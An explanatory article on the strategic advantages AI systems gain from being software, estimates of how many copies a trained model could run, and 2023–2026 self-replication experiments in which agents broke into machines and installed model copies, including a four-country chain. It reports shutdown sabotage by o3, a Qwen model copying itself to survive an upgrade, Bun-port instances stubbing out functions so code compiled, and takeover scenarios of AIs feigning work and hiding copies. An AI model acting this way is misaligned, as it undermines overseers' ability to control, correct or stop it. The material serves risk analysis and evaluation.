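# Software advantages of AI systems over humans: copying, backup, speed and low survival needs

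## What it means for an AI system to be software

An AI system is a computer program together with the machines that run it. People can copy a program, store it, stop it, restart it, and move it to a faster computer or one in another country, none of which they can do with a person. The software advantages of AI systems are the strategic advantages over humans that follow from this difference. The six that come up most often are copying, backup, speed, fast communication, inconspicuousness and low maintenance.

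None of the six advantages requires the system to be smarter than a person, so they matter well before anyone builds a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability. They affect containment (keeping a system within the machines and permissions its operators gave it) and oversight (people's ability to see what a system does and correct or stop it).

### The parts of an AI system

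The weights are the expensive part of an AI system. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the numbers that represent the strength of connection between the nodes of a neural network. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using examples, and the developer then saves them as files. Weights are also called parameters, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has, in billions (B).

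Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model takes in text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. It computes a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights normally stay fixed throughout. The text serves as the running copy's working memory and holds whatever it has picked up since it started, such as the user's request, search results and its own notes. A running copy with its own working memory is called an instance, and a thousand instances with identical weights can each work on a different task.

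A model on its own only produces output. To act, it needs a harness, a surrounding program that lets it use tools, keep notes and work over many steps. Bengio and colleagues call this scaffolding. A model in a harness, acting towards a goal, is an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds to this definition that an agent acts "with little to no human oversight". All of this runs on hardware, usually graphics processors with a lot of memory. Processing capacity is called compute and is measured in operations or in chips and hours.

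The large AI companies mostly keep the weights of their strongest models on guarded servers and sell access to the output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies.

### Which copy counts as the same system

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article on legal liability, describes a "copying problem" in which whoever copies an agent has to choose between taking the weights alone, the weights with the standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. *The Artificial Self* (2026), a paper on how AI models represent themselves, lists six places to draw the boundary: the weights, a persona, a single conversation, the model with its tools and memory, a lineage of successive models, and all instances of the same weights together. The philosopher David Chalmers favours the conversation. In *What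 We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that people talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware.

The choice affects what would count as an escape. Arbel and colleagues doubt that an agent would have escaped just because its weights ended up on an outside server. Its goals might be indexical, meaning that they count as achieved only if that agent itself achieves them, in which case a copy's successes would be worth nothing to the original. They also cite an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again, resistance rose in the models that already showed it. Arbel and colleagues take this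 as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence for that seems weak, since more alarming wording could raise resistance by itself, and Palisade described the effect as smaller, though consistent.

For containment, a copy can be judged simply by what it can do. The same weights on a suitable machine give the same abilities, and a replacement harness is comparatively easy to get. The working memory holds the current plan, the notes and any passwords, so a copy without it keeps its abilities but has to learn what the job was. The weights are therefore the part that must move, unless the agent reaches its model over the internet as a paid service, in which case only the harness and notes need to move.

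### Where the list comes from

Most of the list goes back to Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). Sotala used "digital minds" to cover both artificial general intelligence and uploads, which are hypothetical human minds moved into a computer. He sorted their advantages into four categories: hardware (more speed and memory), self-improvement (rewriting one's own algorithms and motives), co-operation (copying, shared goals, better communication and transfer of skills) and human handicaps (our biases). The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave five hardware and five software advantages in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neither list has a heading for inconspicuousness or low maintenance, although both writers come close to low maintenance when they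 discuss fatigue.

Sotala observed that copying needs only enough hardware, while nearly all the advantages outside the hardware category need minds that are easy to modify. Current models can be copied as files, but they have not proved easy to modify. Anyone with access can look at a model's billions of weights, but hardly anyone can tell what they mean, so a model that could read its own weights would not necessarily know how to improve them.

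### The six advantages and their human counterparts

The human equivalent of copying an AI system is raising a child. According to Sotala, a person takes nine months to gestate and then two to three decades to become productive, and the first eighteen years cost American parents between $216,000 and $252,000 at the time. Bostrom added that every child is born helpless, with no memory of what its parents learned. A copied model starts with everything stored in the original's file, which is why the economist Robin Hanson expected copyable workers to take over large parts of the economy quickly.

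Hardware limits how many copies of a digital mind can run at once, and Sotala estimated that number for a mind using stolen computers. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend computing time, then had 290,000 machines performing about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At the same rate per machine, the largest botnet he cited, a network of 350,000 hijacked computers acting together, would perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁵. He assumed that personal computers would become a hundred times faster and that one mind would need 10¹³ operations per second, so a botnet of that size could run 12,000 copies. The estimate leaves out memory, but a model whose weights do not fit into a machine's memory will barely run there, however fast the processor is.

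Backups can protect an AI system from permanent loss. When an instance stops, only its working memory disappears, and even that survives if somebody saved it. Sotala, following the researcher Carl Shulman, imagined an upload that its operators copy while it is rested, delete when it tires, and replace with the rested "snapshot". In practice, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has committed to preserving its models' weights, partly because of the risk that models act to avoid shutdown.

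Backups benefit whoever controls them, and so far that is nearly always a human. *The Artificial Self* gives the example of a user who tries to manipulate a chatbot, is refused, rolls the conversation back and tries again. The user learns from each attempt, but the chatbot doesn't remember the earlier ones. An AI system that other people can reset at will is in a weaker bargaining position than a human would be.

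People think at the pace of their neurons, and processors switch millions of times faster. Even a small difference adds up: Sotala calculated that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than an extra month every year. Adding processors does not always add speed, though. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel on *n* processors, the task goes faster by a factor of

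1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 90% of a task can run in parallel (*f* = 0.9), a thousand processors make it just under ten times faster, because the remaining tenth still runs one step at a time. A fast system also has to wait, as a person does, for laboratory results, deliveries and signatures.

Humans share what they know by talking and writing. We can only listen or read with understanding so fast, and we misunderstand each other because people attach different concepts to the same word. Copies of one model at least share the same concepts. Bostrom imagined a billion copies that periodically synchronise their databases, so that each knows what any other learned in the past hour, and noted that this requires a common format for memories. Present agents mostly exchange text and files, as human colleagues do, but much faster.

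Humans have bodies that other people can see, follow and lock up. AI systems have none, as Arbel and colleagues stress, and even a single conversation can move between chips on different continents. From outside, a running AI system looks like any other program, but it is much less hidden from whoever controls the machine. Developers can read and change every computation of a model they run, although interpreting what they read is harder. A model usually cannot sense where it is running, so researchers can put it in a simulated environment and watch what it does. Being inconspicuous is therefore most useful to an AI system on machines that their owners don't monitor.

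AI systems need little maintenance, whereas humans need food and sleep. Bostrom wrote that brains tire after a few hours of work and decay permanently after a few decades, while microprocessors do neither; an artificial mind might also lack boredom. Stored weights need only an intact disk, but a running instance needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people supply.

### From advantages to decisive advantages

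These advantages add to what Sotala calls optimisation power, an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. It depends on the agent's mental faculties, allies and resources. Ten thousand copies of an average programmer can do far more than one, even though none is cleverer than the original.

Whether such advantages would settle a conflict is a separate question, which the philosopher John Danaher took up in a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He named the claim that AI could have decisive advantages over humans the "Decisive Advantage Thesis" and described two arguments that depend on it. The first is the mathematician I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and so on. This works only if the machine beats people at every ability that such design requires.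 The second is what Danaher called the doomsday argument. If something vastly more powerful than us has goals that contradict ours, doom is likely. A greater-than-human AI would probably be vastly more powerful than us and would probably have such goals, so doom is likely to follow. The thesis supports the premise about power. Without that premise, he pointed out, a hostile AI is no more worrying than the hostile humans we already live with.

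Danaher judged that Sotala's advantages make a "reasonably powerful case" for the thesis but are "not quite enough in themselves". They would have to be the kind that feeds a loop of self-improvement or leads to a doomsday scenario, and he thought the link to doomsday was somewhat better supported than the link to an intelligence explosion. He was also unsure that AIs would co-operate perfectly, since self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine.

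His caution applies more strongly to a system with only human-level ability. Each of the six advantages depends on machines that keep running, so none is decisive if someone else can switch those machines off. But his comparison with hostile humans assumes that each hostile mind has one body, which isn't true of a system that can be copied. Which consideration matters more depends on how easily copies can spread, and that can partly be calculated.

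### Size and transfer time

The size of a model's file follows from two numbers:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with 26 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 52 gigabytes (GB). Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 13 GB, which fits in the memory of many home computers. Running the model requires somewhat more than 13 GB, because working memory also takes up space.

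The time to move a file is its size divided by the bandwidth of the connection. Connection speeds are given in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, so the file size must first be multiplied by eight. A 119 GB file is 952 gigabits, which takes 952 seconds, or about 16 minutes, at 1 gigabit per second and around two hours and forty minutes at 100 megabits per second. These are minimum times, since real connections seldom run at their full rated speed.

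### Who could still stop it

Exfiltration means moving weights out of their authorized holder's systems. Self-replication goes further, because the AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. If it also acquires resources and copes with new obstacles, researchers call this autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). An older kind of self-copying program, the computer worm, spreads from machine to machine without AI.

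On 12 October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from replicating across household devices, and that there would be no central point from which to switch such a system off, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*. In its tests, small models could do parts of the process but struggled to complete all of it. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," two of the researchers wrote, as quoted in Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI*.

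Bengio and colleagues count the power to halt a system as part of controlling it, and reserve "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Many cases fall in between. A developer may have lost a model that a cloud company can still shut down, or a cloud company may be unable to stop a copy running on a single computer that its owner could unplug. Assessing any particular case therefore means asking which of the six properties the system shows, what limits each one, and who could still stop the system.

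## One trained model run as a workforce of copies

Training a large AI model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies. In a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the compute that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, used "human-level" to mean able to do more or less anything that a person working remotely at a computer can do.

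Karnofsky argued that AI could overpower humanity without being much smarter than people. Several hundred million copies would be more than a thousand times Google's staff, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He compared them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. He said we would worry about those people even though they were no smarter than us and weren't physically here.

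### Deriving the estimate

The estimate is a single division:

copies running for a year = training operations ÷ (operations per second per copy × seconds in a year).

Karnofsky assumed 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ operations per second for each copy. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so one copy needs 3.15 × 10²¹ operations a year. The computing power used for training could therefore run about 320 million copies for a year.

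He adapted both inputs from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report on when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world drastically. The research institute Epoch AI describes the report's framework as treating compute as the key bottleneck to progress. To estimate the cost of running such a system, Cotra started from the brain and imagined evolution starting over with each neuron replaced by *N* simple processors, each performing one operation per second. She asked how large *N* must be for human-level intelligence to appear on a similar timescale. She put *N* somewhere between 1 and 10,000, so this step alone leaves the running cost uncertain by a factor of ten thousand.

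Karnofsky assumed that running the system would take about a tenth of the compute in Cotra's central estimate. His figure for training compute was about ten times her central estimate of what would be available in 2036, the year he assumed the system would arrive. Raising only the running compute to her central estimate reduces the number of copies to 32 million. Karnofsky wrote that using her central estimates throughout would strengthen his point, but this is true only if the training compute then rises by a larger factor than the running compute.

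Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* relays a finding that Cotra's forecast underestimated how fast effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) would grow each year. Faster growth brings the forecast date forward, but it affects the number of copies only if training and running costs change by different amounts.

### The same sum for a present-day model

Running a current model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. (Many models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and those are the active ones.) Training takes about six, or three times as many.

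We can redo Karnofsky's calculation by assuming that training took 10²⁶ operations, each copy handles 10 tokens per second around the clock, and the chips run the model as efficiently as they trained it. Ten tokens per second is about 450 words a minute, much faster than people type. These are rough assumptions, not measurements of a particular model.

| Active parameters | Training tokens this implies | Operations per second per copy | Copies running for a year |
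|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1,700 trillion | 2 × 10¹¹ | 16 million |
| 100 billion | 170 trillion | 2 × 10¹² | 1.6 million |
| 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 2 × 10¹³ | 160,000 |

With a fixed training budget, a model ten times larger gives a tenth as many copies. But the small models in the table would need implausible amounts of training text. Developers who disclose how much text they train on usually report tens of trillions of tokens, so the bottom row is the most realistic.

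If we know how many tokens a model was trained on, we don't need its size to estimate how many copies its training compute could run. Each token takes three times as much compute in training as at inference, so the compute that trained a model can process three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, that is about 50 trillion tokens at inference, enough to run 160,000 copies for a year at 10 tokens per second each.

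Karnofsky's 320 million copies are about 2,000 times as many, so at the same speed his estimate implies about 2,000 times as much training data. That could be right, because in Cotra's framework a model may have to learn from long tasks that give feedback only at the end. This increases the compute needed to train the model but not the compute needed to run a copy. If human-level AI needs a lot of this practice, the number of copies moves towards Karnofsky's figure. If training closer to today's is enough, the first workforce would be the size of a city's workforce.

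### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The agents may run on several Claude models, so they aren't necessarily all copies of one.

Anthropic also said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

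People can't read everything that 30,000 agents do. Mint reports that an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. Another system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. Oversight therefore depends mostly on other software, including how well it selects the cases that people see.

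How much the agents speed up research is harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing the research. Doubling a whole company's speed is a large effect, though a modest one for 30,000 additional workers.

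### Sixty-four copies on one job

The port of Bun shows in more detail how copies divide up work. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript code, and it belongs to Anthropic. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. By Bun's own account, he did this between 3 and 14 May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, using about 50 automated workflows. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 instances of the model each, so about 64 copies were working at the same time.

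Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide for the other instances. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. One instance translated a file, at least two others looked for faults, and another corrected them. At its fastest, the group wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

None of the code worked at first. A later reorganisation revealed about 16,000 errors that stopped it from compiling into a runnable program, and the instances worked through them in parallel. They then ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

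If his estimate is right, each copy got less done per hour than an engineer would have. Three engineers working 2,000 hours each would put in 6,000 hours in a year, while 64 copies running day and night for 11 days put in almost 17,000. The job still finished in 11 days because there were 64 copies and they didn't sleep.

The port also helps correct the assumption of 10 tokens per second. Bun reports 690 million tokens of output and 5.9 billion tokens of new input, plus 72 billion tokens of stored input that the servers did not have to reprocess from scratch. Averaged over 64 copies and 11 days, each copy wrote about 11 tokens and read about 97 new ones per second. Agents read far more than they write because they have to look at files, error messages and test results. At about 100 tokens per second, the number of copies in the table's bottom row falls from 160,000 to 16,000.

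Calculations based on existing chips give similar figures. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and they reach a tenth of that speed when running models. At 100 tokens per second per copy, they could run about 50,000 copies of a model with a trillion active parameters, or 500,000 copies of one with 100 billion. Each copy of the larger model needs 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴ for running a copy looks reasonable for today's agents. His result is much higher mainly because he assumed ten thousand times as much training compute.

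The port needed favourable conditions. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens without knowing how well it will work. Most jobs lack tests like these, which made more than a million automatic checks of whether the result was right.

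Merging the new code didn't finish the project either. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, found that, as of 27 July, Bun had not published a new version since 12 May. The copies were proposing changes faster than the project could test and merge them, and between 9 and 27 July the number of open change requests from the project's bot rose from 1,277 to 2,475. Each request takes about 40 minutes to test and merge, so handling them one at a time would take more than two months.

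### What copies gain beyond numbers

A group of human workers has to train every new member. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton explains why digital systems can avoid this, contrasting ordinary digital computing with what he calls "mortal computation". A digital model's weights work equally well on any suitable machine, so its knowledge survives when one machine breaks. In mortal computation, the learned values suit the quirks of one physical device and are useless on another. Such hardware could be much cheaper and use less energy, but its knowledge is lost when it fails, just as a brain's is when it dies.

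Hinton has since stressed that identical digital models can also learn together. Each copy trains on different data and computes changes to its weights. The copies then average these changes and all apply the result, so each benefits from data that only the others have processed. Exchanging one 16-bit number for every weight of a 100-billion-parameter model transfers 1.6 trillion bits, far more than any conversation between people.

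This happens during training, so 30,000 working agents don't automatically learn from each other. They can share notes, as Sumner's instances did with their translation guide, and the developer can use records of their work to train the next version. Present agents therefore get the advantage Hinton describes after a delay, and the developer decides what goes into the update.

Whole teams can also be copied. Carl Shulman explored this for emulations, also called uploads, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010). Suppose a team of emulations has learned to work together unusually well. Its owner can save the team in that state, which a company can't do with its best human department, and then run many copies, delete those that have finished or gone wrong, and restore the saved version for the next job.

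Deletion is a problem if each copy wants to survive. Shulman argued that competition would favour emulations that don't mind being deleted, because groups whose members accept deletion for a shared goal can use their hardware more productively. He called such groups superorganisms, and thought their unity could make it easier for them to override human values. The same unity could also help solve global coordination problems, since agreements are easier to keep when the parties can trust their own members completely.

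As with backing up a single system, the benefit goes to whoever controls the saved copies. Shulman's scenario becomes worrying when the group itself controls them, because it could then select members for loyalty.

### Wages when workers can be copied

Copying increases the amount of work that gets done, but it can also lower wages, as Hanson argued in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). If an upload can earn more than it costs to run, the upload or an investor who lends it money for hardware can profit by making another copy. More copies compete for the same work, so the wage falls until it is close to the cost of running one more copy. This happens even if most uploads refuse to be copied, since a few willing ones can supply the entire market. Humans who compete for the same jobs have to accept the same wage, even if it is too low to feed them.

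The Bun port gives a rough idea of this cost. Bun says the port cost around $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers, or about $10 per copy per hour. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineer-years, so human engineers would have had to charge less than $28 an hour to be cheaper. Gergely notes that the tokens cost Anthropic less, because its prices include a margin.

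But the $165,000 leaves out staff time, the machines that ran the tests and everything after the merge. Lockwood suggested that if the work was still costing $10,000 a day, the total was approaching $800,000 by late July, or more than $130 for each hour in Sumner's estimate. This shows that the price of running copies can be a small part of the price of finished work, but Lockwood was guessing at the daily cost, so engineers would not necessarily have been cheaper.

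Hanson's argument also depends on the supply of hardware continuing to grow. If chips are scarce, developers bid up their price and copies become more expensive to run. Pay for work that copies can do may then stay high for some time, but most of the money goes to the chips' owners.

### Scarce chips and work that cannot be divided

Karnofsky's estimate assumes that the developer uses all its training compute to run copies. The same chips can also train the next model, run experiments or serve customers, so a workforce of copies has to be worth more than any other use of them. Anthropic also has to divide computing power within its research. Mint reports that about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work in a sample week in July.

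Karnofsky saw his figure as a starting point, because copies that do valuable work can earn money to rent more hardware and can look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. He also considered a world in which people choose to give human-level AI only a small part of the available compute. Following Shulman, he described this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", because anyone who bought or rented enough of the remaining capacity could quickly create many AIs. Scarcity of compute therefore offers less protection when the chips already exist but are being used for other things.

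Some work can't be divided among copies, however many chips there are. The Bun instances had to share disks and folders, and Sumner recalls that one slow search command was enough to freeze the machine's storage for minutes. At Anthropic, human review of code has become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder. This is an example of Amdahl's law, with human review as the part that doesn't speed up.

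A company can remove that bottleneck by letting AI review the code as well, but it then gives up some oversight. Delays from the outside world would remain. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* cites Anthropic's example of a drug whose effects appear only over decades of use.

It is still unclear how much such delays hold back AI research. According to thezvi, METR observed no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. He adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't check the most relevant evidence.

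### Shared errors and conflicting goals

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a reviewer misses one bug in five, two reviewers whose mistakes are independent will both miss only 4% of bugs. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all copies share, two copies will both miss about 11% of bugs, and a thousand copies will still all miss 10%.

Something like this happened during the Bun port. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, instances began replacing the functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. The finished port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), although at least two other Claude instances had reviewed every change. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a check that always runs in Zig disappears from the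 finished program in Rust, and a necessary step disappeared with it. Human reviewers might have missed these regressions too, so we can't tell from the port how much the shared weights contributed.

Copies are also easy to correct all at once. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the placeholders stopped within a few hours. A human organisation would struggle to change a habit that quickly. External tests catch some mistakes that the copies share, and reviewers built on a different model may catch others.

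Because the copies are the same, people overseeing them can study one in depth and learn something about all the others. But a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest, and monitoring software that runs on a related model may miss the same things as the agents it monitors.

Copies with the same weights can still have different goals. Within minutes of starting on all the files, Sumner's instances were interfering with each other. One set aside unfinished work in the shared folder, another brought it back, and a command to discard uncommitted changes followed. Each instance was pursuing its own task, not trying to sabotage the others. Sumner had to ban the commands and split the work into four separate folders.

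He also set copies against each other. An instance that had written code tended to defend it, so he gave the reviewing to instances with a fresh working memory, whose only job was to find faults. A difference in instructions was enough to turn copies of one model into opponents, at least on this task. Developers can use this to make copies check each other, and it counts against the idea that a workforce of copies would automatically act as one.

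Karnofsky assumed, rather than argued, that the AIs would coordinate against humans, and asked what would happen then. He considered the objection that many companies and governments will have AI, so none of them can overpower the rest. He answered that this balance fails if the AIs share goals that differ from ours, because what matters then is the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. The Bun port can't settle whether AIs would coordinate against humans. Copies with different jobs might still share a deeper aim that training put into the weights, and agents can reach agreement by exchanging messages, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

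Even a united workforce would at first run on its developer's chips, where people could switch it off. Karnofsky accepted that this makes things harder for the AIs, but didn't find it very reassuring. He suggested that they might recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or pretend to work for the company while using its machines for their own purposes. Both plans require copies that nobody notices or that run on machines the developer doesn't control.

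## The 2026 experiment in which models copied themselves to other computers

In May 2026, Palisade Research published an experiment in which AI agents broke into other computers and launched working copies of a model on them. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most successful agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in 81% of the runs where it accepted the task. The researchers had made the computers easy to break into, and Opus copied another company's model rather than itself. Still, they believe this was the first test to cover the whole process from break-in to working copy.

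### The 2023 evaluation

In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, introduced the idea of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), which requires an agent to acquire resources as well as copy itself. METR tested simple agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on twelve tasks, ranging from searching a computer's files to setting up an open-weight model on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

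### The Fudan studies and the "red line"

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had more success with open-weight models by setting an easier task. In December 2024 they reported that Meta's Llama 3.1 (70B) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (72B) had made running copies of themselves in five and nine out of ten trials, respectively. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 models, 11 of which succeeded at least once in ten trials. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a mid-range home computer, succeeded three times.

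The target was a container, a sealed-off part of a server that behaves like a separate computer. The researchers gave each agent the login details and told it to make a running copy of itself there, without explaining how. The agent had to move its weights and harness, work out which software was missing, install it and start everything. A trial succeeded if the copy replied to a tester's greeting. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark succeeded more often (correlation 0.69).

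The December paper claimed that these systems had crossed a red line, a limit that AI should never pass. Pan and colleagues add that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own, stronger models and found that the models could do only a few of the key steps. The researchers suspect the companies' harnesses did not bring out everything the models could do.

Whether the Fudan models crossed a red line depends on whose definition is used. They crossed the one in a consensus statement by Yoshua Bengio and other scientists, which rules out any AI system that is *able* to copy itself without human approval and help. The ministers at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul were concerned about replication without human permission, and at Fudan humans had asked for the copies. The models also fell short of ARA, since the researchers gave them the machines. The scientists' red line seems too easy to cross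 to be a useful warning, because copying files and starting a program is routine work for an agent that can use a command line.

Pan and colleagues say that in one case Qwen2.5-72B copied itself without explicit instructions to do so. They had told it that an upgrade would permanently shut down the old system, and it set up a copy of the old system on another machine. But they had also told it to keep the system running through the upgrade, and copying was one way to do that. The case shows that a model can copy itself as a means to an assigned goal, which is worrying, but it doesn't show that the model wanted to survive for its own sake.

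### Testing the steps separately

*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), splits the broader idea of ARA into four abilities: obtaining model weights, obtaining money or compute, setting up copies on new machines, and keeping control of those machines. It tests them with 20 evaluations. The best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the evaluations, and on the hardest versions of nine. Every model failed a test that required faking an identity check for financial services.

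Testing the steps separately is better at ruling out replication than at proving it possible. A model that can't do a necessary step probably can't replicate. But if a model succeeds at each of four independent steps 60% of the time, it will complete all four in only about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). AISI therefore doesn't claim that passing every component test means a model can replicate.

AISI reports that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were best at obtaining money and compute, and weaker at setting up copies and keeping access to them. AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't mean a model would try to replicate spontaneously.

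### How Palisade's test worked

Palisade combined the steps and added a break-in. Most runs used two containers on a server with powerful graphics processors. The agent ran in one, and the other held a website with a planted security flaw and no defences. The website also stored login details that gave access to the rest of the machine.

Palisade gave the agent a target and instructed it to break in, find the login details and set up a complete copy of the model and its harness. It didn't tell the agent what the flaw was or how to move the files. A run succeeded if the copied model answered a request. Palisade ran more than 1,000 experiments with different wordings, flaws and set-ups.

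Alibaba's Qwen models had to copy themselves, while GPT and Claude had to install Qwen because their own weights aren't publicly available, as Min explained in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). Only the Qwen runs were therefore strictly self-replication. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, it installed a model weaker than itself. Palisade included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up.

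The table gives the results of the first break-in for every model.

| Model | Weights copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
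| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but it changes the results a lot. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it made a working copy in only 15% of all its runs. The samples are also small. With refusals left out, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6 and 20% to 50% for GPT-5.4.

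Palisade points out that the small Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4. This doesn't show that the two are equally capable, because the Qwen agents passed the copying to a second agent with an empty working memory, while GPT-5.4 had to do everything in one session.

### What improved in a year

Opus's success rate rose from 6% to 81% between the versions of May 2025 and February 2026. Based on Palisade's step-by-step figures, the improvement seems to have come in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but moved the weights across in only eight, started the model in four and got an answer from it in two. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time and moved the weights in 32 of 37 runs, but got an answer in only six. Opus 4.6 broke into the target in 35 of 36 runs and got an answer in 29.

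On these easy targets, almost all of the year's progress came from improvement at installing and running a large model. Developers want their models to be good at this ordinary technical work, so the ability is difficult to hold back. Because the targets were easy, the experiment doesn't measure how much better Opus became at breaking into well-defended machines.

Qwen3.5-122B also failed in most runs after breaking in. It took full control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs it accepted, but its second agent started work in only 15 and produced nine working copies. Air and colleagues say that failures at this stage typically came from a full working memory or a transfer that timed out, rather than a lack of ability. A better harness might fix both problems. The team didn't try to optimise the harness or train any model for the task, so the success rates could probably be higher.

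### A chain through four countries

Copies are much harder to contain if they can make more copies. To test whether a model could do this, Palisade rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single set of instructions. The model broke into the American machine, copied itself there and passed on the instructions. The new copy did the same to the Finnish machine, and the next copy to the Indian one. Each target machine had a different security flaw, and no human intervened.

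The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each. Palisade then stopped the experiment, although the last copy was still working and could have continued. Palisade had set up each machine to find the next target under the same name, so the copies didn't have to search the internet for targets. Every target also had a graphics processor with enough memory to run a copy.

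One successful chain shows that this can happen, but not how often. If each step worked a third of the time, as in the table, a three-step chain with one attempt per step would succeed about once in 27 tries.

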